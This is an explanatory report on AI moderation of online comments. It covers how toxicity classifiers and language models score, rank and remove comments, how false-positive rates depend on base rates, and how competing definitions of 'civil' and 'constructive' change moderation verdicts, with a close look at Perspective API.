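# AI moderation of online discussion and the meaning of "constructive"

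## How online discussion is moderated and what AI does in it

Moderation is any action that decides what people can say in a discussion, what they see of it, or which contributions are encouraged. Large platforms such as Facebook and YouTube moderate discussions, as do newspapers with comment sections and volunteers who run a single forum. AI now does much of this work. It deletes comments, sorts them and adds notes to them, and in some experiments it joins the conversation.

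The European Union's Digital Services Act defines moderation more narrowly. In the text from the Council of the EU, "content moderation" covers what a provider does about material that is illegal or breaks the provider's own terms, including demotion, removal and the suspension of accounts. The Act treats the ordering of permitted posts separately, under "recommender system". This distinction does little to explain why a discussion turned out as it did, since a comment that nobody scrolls down to has about the same effect as a deleted one. The wider sense of "moderation" therefore includes ranking, annotation and facilitation as well as removal.

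York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, trace automated moderation from spam filters and keyword blacklists, through tools that match uploads against known child abuse images, to Facebook's announcement in 2017 that it had begun using AI on violent extremist posts. A year later Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material Facebook removed, AI flagged 99% before any person saw it. In 2020 the pandemic cut the number of human reviewers just as people began spending more time on social media, and platforms filled the gap with software. The digital-rights group EFF, for which York and McSherry write, asked at the time that the change be temporary, but it became permanent.

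By late 2026 automated review is routine. Platforms must report their decisions to restrict content in the EU, and the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion such reports for a six-month period of 2026, 43% of them for fully automated decisions. Most concern product listings on shopping services, so the figure is a poor guide to comment threads. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, according to the Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). General language models are replacing dedicated toxicity filters, which score comments for rudeness. The best-known filter, Jigsaw's *Perspective API*, shuts down on December 31, according to its site. Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) that Meta is cutting back on outside reviewers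 in favour of tools built on language models. Crowd annotation, in which users write and rate notes on misleading posts, has spread from X to Meta's Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta reports 1.4 million US contributors and 50,000 notes after a year and a half, and it began a test in sixteen Latin American countries in September, according to Mündges's *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (2026). Some contributors are AI systems, and on X eight of them wrote half of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

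### What a moderator can do

A local news site might receive 100,000 reader comments a month and have two editors to moderate them. At ten seconds a comment, reading them all would take about 278 hours, which is most of the editors' combined working time for the month, and they have other work to do.

Three kinds of software could help, and together they cover every action the editors can take. A classifier scores a text on one property, such as rudeness. A ranking algorithm puts items in order. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, interprets and writes text as instructed.

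| Action | What happens on the news site | AI that does it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | The comment disappears for everyone | A classifier or language model picks it out; software deletes it or an editor confirms |
| Hide | The comment waits for an editor, or sits behind a click | The same systems, often with a lower bar for acting |
| Warn | The writer sees a notice before posting | A classifier that scores the draft |
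| Ask for a rewrite | The writer receives a suggested rewording | A language model |
| Rank | Some comments rise to the top and others sink | A ranking algorithm, often fed by classifiers |
| Annotate | A note with context appears under the comment | Volunteers or language models write notes; an algorithm selects which to show |
| Facilitate | A participant asks questions, or sums up where people agree | A language model |

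One scoring system can support several of these actions. The forum software Discourse had an official plugin that sent posts to Perspective for a toxicity score. Administrators could set one score at which the writer saw a warning before posting, and another at which a submitted post went to the moderators.

People who don't work for the platform can also set the rules. In June 2026, YouTube introduced a comment search that matches meaning rather than exact keywords. *YouTube adds AI-powered comment filtering* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how a channel owner can type "comments about my appearance" and then review, answer or hide the comments the AI groups under that phrase. Which comments count as unwanted depends on the owner's wording and how the model interprets it.

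Moderation actions also interfere with one another. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human* (Gilbert, 2026) is by a researcher who also moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about history. Reddit promotes posts with many upvotes, and posts gather more upvotes the longer they have been up, so a quick joke ranks above an answer that took a day to write. The volunteer moderators therefore remove everything that is not an in-depth answer, including links and harmless one-liners. A forum that ranked posts differently might need to remove much less.

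### Classifiers, thresholds and language models

To build a classifier, developers collect many texts, pay people to label them, and adjust the program until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The scores usually run from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, defined toxicity as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to make people leave a discussion, and this definition has since become standard. A high toxicity score means that the text resembles those the labellers marked as toxic.

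Somebody has to choose the threshold, the score at which the system acts. The news site might hide every comment that scores above 0.9, send those between 0.6 and 0.9 to an editor, and publish the rest. The training data doesn't determine the right thresholds, which depend on how bad the site's staff think it is to publish a nasty comment compared with losing a decent one, and on how many comments the two editors can read.

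A ranking algorithm also uses scores, but it sorts by them instead of applying a cutoff. The score may be a count of upvotes, the predicted chance that a reader will click or reply, a classifier's output, or a weighted sum of these. If the news site subtracts a toxicity score from the predicted number of likes, somebody has to decide how many likes to deduct for a given level of toxicity.

Developers train large language models on enormous quantities of writing and then train them further to follow instructions, so an editor can paste a site's comment policy into one and ask whether a comment breaks it. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) contrasts this with a conventional classifier, which learns what to flag from one fixed set of labels and may need new labels or further training when the policy changes. An editor can give a language model a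 new policy, along with examples of past decisions, at the time of use.

The same study tested hybrid systems, which accept written rules but return a choice and a probability instead of free text. Such a system could help a site with two editors by deciding the cases where its confidence is high and leaving the rest to people. To check this, Mazzoni and Failla counted the decisions with a reported confidence of at least 0.8 and how many of them were right. For one system, Jev, confidence was a usable guide in several settings, but it was not consistently calibrated, so a stated 80% did not always mean the system was right 80% of the time. For the other, Laya, confidence was less useful for telling right decisions from wrong ones. Reported confidence therefore needs testing before a site uses it to decide which cases go to people.

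### False positives and misses

A moderation system can flag an acceptable comment, which is a false positive, or let a bad one through, which is a miss. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable comments that the system flags. How much trouble a given false positive rate causes depends on the base rate, which is the share of all comments that are bad.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) provides real figures for a case close to the imaginary news site. Yue compared several systems on 1.25 million comments from news sites, which crowd raters had already labelled. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, and 7.6% of comments met that threshold. At the imaginary site's volume, that would be 7,600 toxic comments and 92,400 acceptable ones a month. Two of the systems were Detoxify, an open classifier trained on data from Jigsaw, and Claude Haiku, a small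 language model from Anthropic, which Yue asked to place each comment on a scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". Applying the measured error rates to the imaginary site gives roughly these monthly totals:

| System | Toxic comments flagged | Toxic comments missed | Acceptable comments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, threshold 0.6 | 2,640 | 4,960 | 1,110 |
| Detoxify, lower threshold | 4,120 | 3,480 | 3,510 |
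| Claude Haiku | 4,950 | 2,650 | 17,370 |
| One human rater | 4,520 | 3,080 | 6,010 |

The two Detoxify rows come from the same classifier at different thresholds. For one of them, Yue lowered the threshold until the classifier flagged as many comments as the crowd had called toxic. On the news site, this would catch about 1,480 more toxic comments a month but raise 2,400 more false alarms. Haiku caught the most toxic comments, but the crowd agreed with fewer than a quarter of its flags, partly because Haiku flagged more comments than the crowd did. When Yue instead had Haiku rate a sample of the comments from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many as the crowd did, its false positive rate fell from 18.8% to 5.2%, and the share of toxic comments it caught fell from 65% to 37%.

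Suppose instead that the news site receives only 1,000 toxic comments a month. With the same error rates, Detoxify at the stricter threshold would flag about 350 of them, along with about 1,190 acceptable comments. More than three quarters of its flags would be wrong, compared with about 30% in the previous example. Because the share of wrong flags depends on how common toxic comments are, error rates measured on one site can mislead moderators on another.

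Whether these numbers are tolerable depends on the action that follows. A site can reasonably set a lower threshold for warnings than for removals, because an unnecessary warning wastes a few seconds of a writer's time, while an unnecessary removal silences somebody.

The last row of the table shows that a single human rater missed about 40% of the comments that a majority of the other raters called toxic. Most comments in the collection had only four raters, so a "miss" here is a disagreement with a small vote, and some of those votes would have gone the other way with different raters.

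### Measuring what happens to the people

Agreement with labels doesn't show whether a discussion leaves people better disposed towards each other, so many experiments on moderation survey the participants. These experiments most often measure affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. It differs from ideological polarisation, which is how far apart people's policy positions are. For example, two voters can want nearly the same tax rate and still detest each other's party.

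The usual instrument is the feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The American National Election Studies, an academic survey, has included such questions since 1968. Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50.

Movements on this 100-degree scale tend to be small. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment in which people saw less hostile partisan content in their feeds and their warmth towards the other party rose by 2.11 degrees. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more of this content cooled by 2.48 degrees. These shifts equal about 3 and 3.6 years of the long-term rise in partisan animosity in the United States. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first, the range of true effects reasonably compatible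 with the data, runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and only just excludes zero. The figures also measure only feelings towards the other party, so they match the change in the gap between feelings towards the two parties only if feelings towards one's own party do not change.

Other studies report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. If warmth towards the other party has a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a shift of 2 degrees is an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. This unit lets readers compare effects on a 100-point thermometer with effects on, say, a five-point question about trust. A drawback is that the same 2-degree shift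 becomes 0.2 standard deviations in a group whose answers spread half as widely.

### What each system is aiming at

Every system in the first table optimises for something. A toxicity filter is trained to match its raters' judgments, and a ranking by upvotes puts popular comments first. The algorithm behind crowd annotation selects notes that users who usually disagree both find helpful, while a language model with a policy in its prompt applies that wording as best it can. Somebody chose each of these targets, whether an engineer, a company, a few thousand paid raters or the owner of a YouTube channel. EFF argues that this makes automated moderation more than a technical problem, and that its design should be accountable to the communities it affects most.

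We can ask of any such system who decided what it should aim at and whether it measures what people wanted. The news site's editors want readers who disagree to keep talking to each other, but the available filter learned from raters, and those in Yue's collection saw each comment without the one it answered. Such a filter can easily pass a courteous falsehood and may reject a blunt, accurate correction. The editors have to say what a good comment is before they can tell whether the filter is doing what they want.

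## What "civil" and "constructive" are taken to mean

On the imaginary news site with two editors, a reader answers someone who is pleased with the result of a local vote:

> My mother's dialysis clinic was ten minutes away. Since you voted to close it, she drives seventy minutes each way, three times a week. You did that to save forty dollars a year. Shame on you.

Two editors who want civil and constructive discussion can understand a comment equally well and still disagree about whether to delete it or pin it to the top of the page, because they mean different things by "civil" and "constructive".

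### From a word to a number

Social scientists have had the same trouble for decades with words such as "democracy" and "ideology". In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend the social scientists' method to people who evaluate AI. The method starts from the concept, which is the loose range of things people mean by a word. Evaluators narrow the concept to one explicit definition, the construct, and specify which observable things count as instances of it. They then turn the construct into measurements through a procedure called the operationalisation, which includes the instructions for raters, the choice of raters, any classifier trained on their answers and the rule for combining those answers.

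Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. A team might narrow this to a list of patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and then add up how often each pattern appears in a text. It also has to decide who does the counting, which could change the totals. Linguists are good at spotting patterns, members of the groups have experience that linguists may lack, and crowd workers are probably cheapest but may need more training.

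Two honest teams can therefore measure civility differently because they have chosen different constructs. If one team looks for rude wording and the other for disrespect towards people's rights, better classifiers won't make their results agree. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that such disputes are about values and should be held openly. When experts conduct them in mathematics, the people whom the system affects most have trouble joining in. The paper is about fairness, which it calls "essentially contested" because people hold several understandings of it that can conflict, and civility fits that description too.

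Even if the teams share a definition, they may also get different numbers because they show the model different amounts of context. Yue wrote two versions of the same toxicity question for language models. One contained only the comment to be rated, while the other added the comment it replied to, with an instruction to rate only the reply. "Shame on you" may seem worse on its own than under a post that gloats about the closure.

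The choice of what to count can matter just as much. *Examining Discursive Features in Crowdsourced Deliberation* analyses an online deliberation in which participants gave reasons in 71% of comments but presented evidence in only 8%. A team could judge that discussion well reasoned or not, depending on which of the two it counted.

Raters given the same definition may still apply it differently. In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) asked 40 crowd workers to judge posts for qualities the researchers were considering for a dataset. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 depending on the quality, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After the researchers refined the definitions, the range in a second pilot was 0.12 to 0.43. The clearer wording improved agreement on almost every quality, but agreement on some remained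 close to chance. Even high agreement wouldn't have shown that the raters were measuring the right thing.

### Good manners and democratic respect

*Democracy online* (Papacharissi, 2004) distinguishes civility from politeness, though many people use the words interchangeably. It treats politeness as a matter of etiquette and civility as respect for the collective traditions of democracy, including other people's standing as members of a democracy. By this definition, a driver who cuts someone off is rude but not uncivil.

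To test the distinction, two coders read 268 messages from ten political newsgroups, an early form of internet forum. They marked a message as impolite if it contained, for example, name-calling, vulgarity, sarcasm or capitals used for shouting. They marked it as uncivil if the writer threatened democracy or other people's rights, or stereotyped someone.

The coders found 59 impolite messages and 38 uncivil ones. In total, 80 messages were one or both, so only 17 were both. A moderator who deleted every impolite message would have removed 42 that were rude but not uncivil, and left 21 of the 38 uncivil ones in place. One of those 21 was a long white supremacist manifesto that contained no rude words.

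A comparison between platforms can reverse depending on whether researchers measure incivility or intolerance. *Incivility in COVID-19 Vaccine Mandate Discourse and Moral Foundations* cites earlier research in which Facebook had less uncivil discussion than Twitter but more intolerant comments.

Papacharissi's checklist fits the definition imperfectly. It treats even a mild label such as "liberal" as a stereotype. A rant that called people who complained about petrol prices "SUV driving spoiled rotten consumers" also counted as uncivil, although Papacharissi thought it did the discussion no real harm. One lapse was enough to mark a whole message, whether it had 16 words or 1,237. Papacharissi defends this by arguing that a single attack on democratic ideals can be worse than twenty others put together. That is reasonable for threats to people's rights but less so for rudeness, because a long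 message gives its writer more chances to slip.

### Reasons, stories and evidence

Much research on comment quality starts from deliberative theory, in which citizens form political opinions by exchanging arguments as equals. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas is its best-known source. *Investigating annotator bias in comment quality and incivility classification by formal education* draws on this tradition and counts communication as good when it is rational (participants give reasons), reciprocal (they answer one another) and respectful, and when everyone can take part on equal terms.

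A wider version of the theory also values emotion and personal stories. In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, Puschmann and three co-authors (2026) call the classic norms of rationality and civility Type I, and emotion and storytelling Type II. They used a language model to score 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on X. The users they call public speakers mostly wrote civil, rational and constructive comments about the common good. Other users engaged more with each other, joked more, and expressed more negative emotion and incivility. A ranking that rewarded only Type I qualities would therefore tend to favor the public speakers' comments, while one that also rewarded people for answering each other would give other users' comments a better chance of ranking highly.

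In *Constructive Language in News Comments*, Kolhatkar and Taboada developed a definition of "constructive" and had crowd workers use it to label comments. *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues, 2024) reports that members of the public surveyed for that work described constructive comments as civil, relevant, specific and backed by appropriate evidence.

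The labelled comments only partly fit that description. Crowd workers marked 21.42% of the non-constructive comments as toxic, and 17.89% of the constructive ones. People may name civility when asked for a definition, yet still value a comment that lacks it. A filter that removed every toxic comment from this collection would also have removed more than a sixth of the constructive ones.

Shahid and colleagues also list definitions with different requirements. For the communication researchers Friess and Eilders, constructive discussion finds common ground and proposes new solutions. Some studies call a disagreement constructive if it ends in a resolution or if the team performs better afterwards, neither of which can be judged from a single comment. Jigsaw's experimental "constructive" score makes politeness part of the definition by covering specific or well-reasoned points made "without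 disrespect or provocation" (*Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*, 2024).

An editor who asks a language model for "constructive" comments without defining the word leaves the definition to the model. Shahid and colleagues showed 103 people in India and the United States pairs of comments replying to threads about Islamophobia or homophobia. Both comments in a pair took the same side, but one argued logically from claim to supporting evidence, while the other weighed opposing viewpoints and looked for a middle way. People tended to find the balanced comment more constructive, and GPT-4, given the same task, was 2.46 times more likely than people to choose it. GPT-4's explanations stressed politeness and the inclusion of contrasting views, while people put more weight on logic and facts. Newer models may choose differently from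 GPT-4, which is now old, but an editor still has to check which meaning a model's choices reflect.

### Understanding across a divide

*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. The definition concerns what happens between groups, so the same comment could bridge divides in one town and deepen them in another. Bridging can succeed without anyone changing their position. In a dispute over a tax to fund a clinic, a voter who thought the other side was exaggerating might learn that it had real patients in mind and still prefer the lower tax.

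The definition also allows for disagreement. Ovadya and Thorburn want to make space for "productive conflict", along with deliberation and cooperation, and they reject the idea that bridging means getting everyone to believe the same things. If two groups came to trust each other more but still disagreed about every item in the county budget, a measure of agreement would not detect the improvement.

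### How moderators judge

Ideal discussions are rare, and good ones often contain some rudeness. *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model* (Heitmayer, 2026) examines how moderators judge discussions, using interviews with 32 Reddit moderators who together oversee 123 communities.

The study analysed the interviews in three ways. Topic modelling, which finds clusters of words that tend to occur together, indicated that moderators talk about quality as something they practise, with motives behind it. A comparison with deliberative theory found that they broadly shared its norms of civility and rationality but departed from its norm of equality. The third analysis attributed this departure to the importance moderators place on keeping out people who act in bad faith, meaning those who repeatedly refuse to repair breaches of the norms, even if this makes participation less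 equal.

A repair is anything that corrects a breach of a norm, as when a moderator warns someone about an insult and the writer withdraws it. Heitmayer concludes that good dialogue depends on people following norms and on continuing repair, which can include temporary bans. *Assessing the quality of online dialogue* (Goddard, 2024), the doctoral thesis that introduced the norm-repair model, gives a reason for emphasising repair. The moderators Goddard interviewed cared less about a breach than about the intention behind it, and they used warnings to find out what that was, since a person who apologises probably got carried away, while one who repeats the insult probably meant it.

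Interviews record what moderators say they do, and moderators may be more patient in an interview than when working through a queue of reports. These moderators can also ban people, so exclusion may seem a more natural remedy to them than to their users. Still, their account explains how a forum can have good discussions despite frequent breaches, which a count of uncivil comments can't explain.

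"Bad faith" has the same problem as "civil". *In Bad Faith* (2026) defines it by features of a comment, such as dismissing evidence, changing the subject, personal attacks, inflammatory language and speculative accusations. A system can look for these in a single comment, but it would need the person's history of warnings and what they did after each one to find bad faith in the moderators' sense.

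### The dialysis comment under each definition

These are plausible verdicts on the dialysis comment, though raters could fairly dispute several of them.

| Definition | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | Probably no | It rebukes someone personally, though without swearing or name-calling |
| Civil, as respect for democratic standing | Yes | It threatens nobody's rights and stereotypes nobody |
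| Deliberative, classic norms | Mixed | It gives a reason against the closure but is harsh to the person it answers |
| Deliberative, with emotion and stories | Yes | The story bears directly on the vote, and the anger conveys what the closure costs |
| Constructive, as specific and evidenced | Mostly yes | It reports times and frequency, but the evidence is one family's experience |
| Constructive, as common ground and solutions | No | It offers neither |
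| Bridging | Unknown | It depends on how people who voted for the closure react |
| Good faith, by norm repair | Unknown | It depends on how the writer responds to a warning |

Small edits would change how the comment is judged. If the writer removed "Shame on you", it would pass most tests of politeness. Changing the phrase to "Shame on you liberals" would make the comment uncivil under Papacharissi's checklist, although the writer's respect for democracy would not have changed. If the writer added "Could the county at least pay for a shuttle?", the comment would propose a solution but still be just as angry.

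The sentence about forty dollars is a separate problem because it is a guess about why the reader voted to close the clinic, and *In Bad Faith* lists speculative accusations as a mark of bad faith. The reader may have voted that way because the clinic was unsafe. If an editor removed only the last three words, the comment would be more polite but would keep its weakest claim.

Splitting "constructive" into several qualities doesn't remove the conflict either. By the definitions Schmer-Galunder and colleagues gave their raters, the comment probably shows compassion, because the writer is concerned for a parent. It also shows moral outrage, which they define as anger, disgust or frustration at people who violate ethical standards. They associate outrage with destructive conflict. Their definition of reasoning excludes "disrespect or provocation", so a strict rater could give the comment no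 credit for its argument because of how it ends. A ranking that rewarded reasoning and penalised outrage would then mark the comment down twice for the same three words.

### The objection from justified anger

Someone might answer the dialysis comment with "I appreciate your concerns, but residents will adapt." This reply breaks no rule of etiquette, and it is easy to write for a person whose own family lives near a hospital. Rules about tone are easiest to follow for people whom a decision doesn't hurt. Critics object that civility rules protect the comfortable and silence people who have good reason to be angry, often the people others most need to hear.

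Papacharissi traces this objection through several earlier writers. The political theorist Nancy Fraser argued that Habermas's public sphere had excluded women and people without property, and that excluded groups form their own discussions. Papacharissi adds that imposing one standard of politeness on all these groups may erase what is distinctive about them. Michael Schudson, who writes on journalism and democracy, argued that "democracy may require withdrawal from civility itself". The German climate comments fit the objection to some extent, since public speakers were more civil than other users, but they don't show whether the other users' anger was justified, or that anyone silenced them for it.

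The agonistic view, named after the Greek word for a contest, treats conflict as a normal part of democratic politics. On this view, moderators should make conflict productive rather than try to remove it. The philosopher Jean-François Lyotard went further, holding that disagreement and even anarchy, rather than rational accord, lead to democratic emancipation. Ovadya and Thorburn partly share this outlook. They describe their aim as "conflict transformation", which means improving how people fight over an issue without interfering in its substance. But they also want trust to grow, and someone who has just lost a clinic may see no reason to trust the people who voted to close it.

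One reply is that moderators should enforce civility but not politeness, acting only on threats to people's rights or attacks against groups. They would then leave the dialysis comment up and remove the courteous manifesto. This answers much of the objection, but moderators would still need a better test for stereotypes than a checklist that flags the word "liberal", because angry people often name the group they blame.

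Others point out that anger harms the people who receive it. Toxicity filters are based on this concern, since Jigsaw defines toxicity by whether a comment is likely to make people leave. Papacharissi cites research on an Indian newsgroup in which heated abuse frequently deterred people from joining in. Dropping rules of politeness also doesn't automatically give excluded people a voice. Papacharissi noticed only five messages signed by women in the whole sample, but the study did not code for gender and internet access was still limited, so rough language may have had little to do with the low number.

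*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* offers more direct evidence, from replies to hateful posts. Insults and angry replies overwhelmingly led to worse discussion, while simply voicing an opinion improved it. This is a good argument against answering hate with anger. It applies less clearly to the dialysis comment, which is a complaint about a public decision and contains both anger and an opinion.

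Moderators can also take milder action than deleting comments. *Resolving the Ethical Tension* proposes reordering them instead, so that a site can encourage a civil atmosphere without denying people their say. Whether this helps a commenter depends on how far down their comment is placed.

Repair may suit this case best. An editor could ask the writer to drop only "Shame on you", which would preserve the story, the figures and most of the anger. The newsgroup messages give some support to the moderators' idea that repair reveals intention. Papacharissi found that rude participants often apologised after they had calmed down, while uncivil ones never retracted anything.

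But a person who believes that the voters deserve shame has a principled reason to refuse the editor's request. After a few refusals, the moderators' test would class that person with the trolls. Silence is also hard to interpret. *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, which studies how people clear up misunderstandings, found that users often start repairs and often leave them unfinished. A writer who never answers the editor may be refusing, or may have closed the page for an unrelated reason.

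## Toxicity filters: from a comment to a score to a decision

Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace Perspective API, Jigsaw's free toxicity filter, to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video gaming. The developers came to believe that abuse stops people from speaking, so holding back some comments might make more people willing to write. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, added the practical reason that many news sites had closed their comment sections because sorting through comments took too much money and time.

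By February 2021 Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). The New York Times used Perspective's scores to approve the comments most likely to pass and to decide which of the rest its moderators should read first. It also opened about a third more articles to comments. Researchers took up Perspective too, and *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it.

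Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes Perspective's closure on December 31, 2026, to advances in AI, falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and Jigsaw's wish to work on other problems. Jigsaw won't help users move to a replacement. Perspective's idea of toxicity will outlast the service because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions.

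### How a comment gets its score

Rieder and Skop report that the process for the original toxicity model began with crowd workers, who saw one comment at a time, without the conversation around it, and rated it on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". Their instructions included eight examples and described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Before starting, workers had to rate several comments for which Jigsaw already had answers.

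Jigsaw then turned the ratings into a label, the share of raters who found the comment toxic. If six out of ten did, the label was 0.6, according to a copy of Jigsaw's documentation published by Apollo, a moderation tool. The early data had at least ten raters per comment, but the later documentation gives a range of three to ten. With three raters, the label can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so one rater's answer changes it by 0.33.

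Next, developers trained a model to predict these labels from the text. Early versions broke a comment into words and learned which words and combinations raters tended to call toxic. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a replacement that reads raw characters, which helps it catch insults disguised with misspellings and emoji. Jigsaw trained it on 38 million labelled records, most of them in English. Where Jigsaw had few comments in a language, it machine-translated labelled English comments and trained on those.

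According to Jigsaw's documentation, a score of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 means that nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic. The score therefore doesn't measure how bad a comment is, and a crude insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the raters miss.

Sites choose their own thresholds. The documentation suggests that a site with few moderators could publish every comment scoring below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. A site with a large team could read every comment but spend longest on those scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is least certain. Jigsaw advised against leaving the decision to software alone. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, explained that "the models make too many errors". Some customers automated more than Jigsaw advised. The gaming platform FACEIT used the scores to warn or ban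 players, who could then appeal to a person.

Jigsaw built a second family of models using New York Times moderators' decisions as labels. The paper gave it 16 million comments dating back to 2007, along with those decisions. One of the models predicts whether a Times moderator would reject a comment. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, told Rieder and Skop that moderators had put most rejected comments under a single tag, "inflammatory", and would have used finer tags if they had known the tags would be used to train a model. Other news outlets later used this model's score to find high-quality comments, and so applied the Times's moderation standards to their own readers.

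### Where the score and the definition part ways

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the raters' instructions joined these two conditions with "or", so either one was enough. A rater could mark the comment about the dialysis clinic as toxic for "Shame on you" without considering whether it would make anybody leave. The model learned from such ratings, so its score can't show which of the two conditions a comment met.

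Perspective also ignores context. Developers could send the preceding comment along with the one they wanted scored, but this did not change the score. "Good riddance" gets the same score under a report about a demolished car park as under an obituary. A study listed on Jigsaw's *Research* page found that a significant subset of labels flipped depending on whether raters saw the context. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, raters judged a higher proportion of comments toxic when they saw it. Supplying context isn't an easy fix, however, because it did not make classifiers more accurate in Jigsaw's study. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective also read only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit the published documentation did not mention. An insult in the third paragraph could therefore go unnoticed.

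Toxicity may not drive people away. If it does, hiding toxic posts should make people stay longer. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) with 742 people who installed a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid from a random half of them any post or comment on Facebook, Twitter or YouTube that Detoxify scored above 0.3. This removed 7% of what these users would otherwise have seen and cut the average toxicity of the text on their screens by 73%.

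These users spent less time on the platforms, including 9% less on Facebook, or 1.3 minutes a day. An index combining time spent, posts read, reactions and other activity fell by 0.054 standard deviations. They spent some of that time on other sites instead, mostly social media that the extension did not filter. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments underneath.

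Toxicity can hold people's attention. The experiment doesn't rule out that it also drives some of them away. Anyone who had already quit these platforms in disgust could not take part, and a person may spend longer on Facebook reading a quarrel they would never dare to join. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also caution that people can spend more time on something and be worse off for it. But the result is hard to reconcile with a definition that treats a reader's likelihood of leaving as a property of the text, because the same comment may attract one reader and repel another, and a single score can't represent both.

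### The same filter on two sets of comments

Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw's 2017 technical documentation describes scores as normalised against a dataset in which half the comments are toxic. No ordinary comment section has such a high proportion of toxic comments, and the difference has large consequences for the imaginary news site.

Suppose 2% of the site's 100,000 monthly comments are toxic. Its filter catches 80% of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 3% of the others. The second column applies the same rates to a test set of equal size in which half the comments are toxic.

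| | News site | Half-toxic test set |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Acceptable comments | 98,000 | 50,000 |
| Toxic comments flagged (80%) | 1,600 | 40,000 |
| Acceptable comments flagged (3%) | 2,940 | 1,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 35% | 96% |

A developer who tested the filter on the second set would conclude that a flag is almost always right, but the two editors would find that nearly two out of three flags on their site are wrong, because acceptable comments there outnumber toxic ones 49 to 1.

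The same reasoning applies to a single score. Suppose that when half of all comments are toxic, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that a comment is toxic, or odds of 9 to 1. On the news site, where 2% of comments are toxic, the starting odds are 2 to 98 instead of even. The odds for this comment therefore become 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18 to 1, which is a 16% chance. The calculation assumes that toxic and acceptable comments on the site otherwise resemble those in the test set, which they may not. An editor can avoid this assumption by reading a few hundred flagged comments and counting how many should have been flagged.

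### What tests of Perspective found

Researchers often summarise a filter's accuracy as an F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of bad texts that the filter catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The example filter has an F1 of 0.87 on the half-toxic set and 0.49 on the news site, where its precision is 35%.

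Gervais and colleagues, whose results Hartmann and colleagues cite, compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with human judgments of whether the tweets were uncivil. The best F1 they found at any threshold was 0.33. A filter would get that F1 if, for example, it caught a third of the uncivil tweets and a third of its flags were right, or if it caught 80% of the uncivil tweets but only about one flag in five was right.

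Researchers who use the tool for a job it wasn't built to do are partly responsible for this failure. Perspective was trained to recognize what people find rude or off-putting in comment threads, and Papacharissi had already shown, using newsgroup messages, how little rudeness and incivility overlap.

Using the wrong measure can change a study's conclusion. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021), people perceived clear differences in civility between three news programs, but Perspective could not reliably distinguish them. It often erred by treating any mention of a group's identity as a sign of incivility, and such mentions are common in American politics. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) found that uncivil tweets by members of parliament increased between 2017 and 2022. When the analysis was repeated with Perspective scores,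 populist parties still stood out, but the increase over time disappeared. The paper attributes this to Perspective's known weaknesses in comparing texts across periods and languages.

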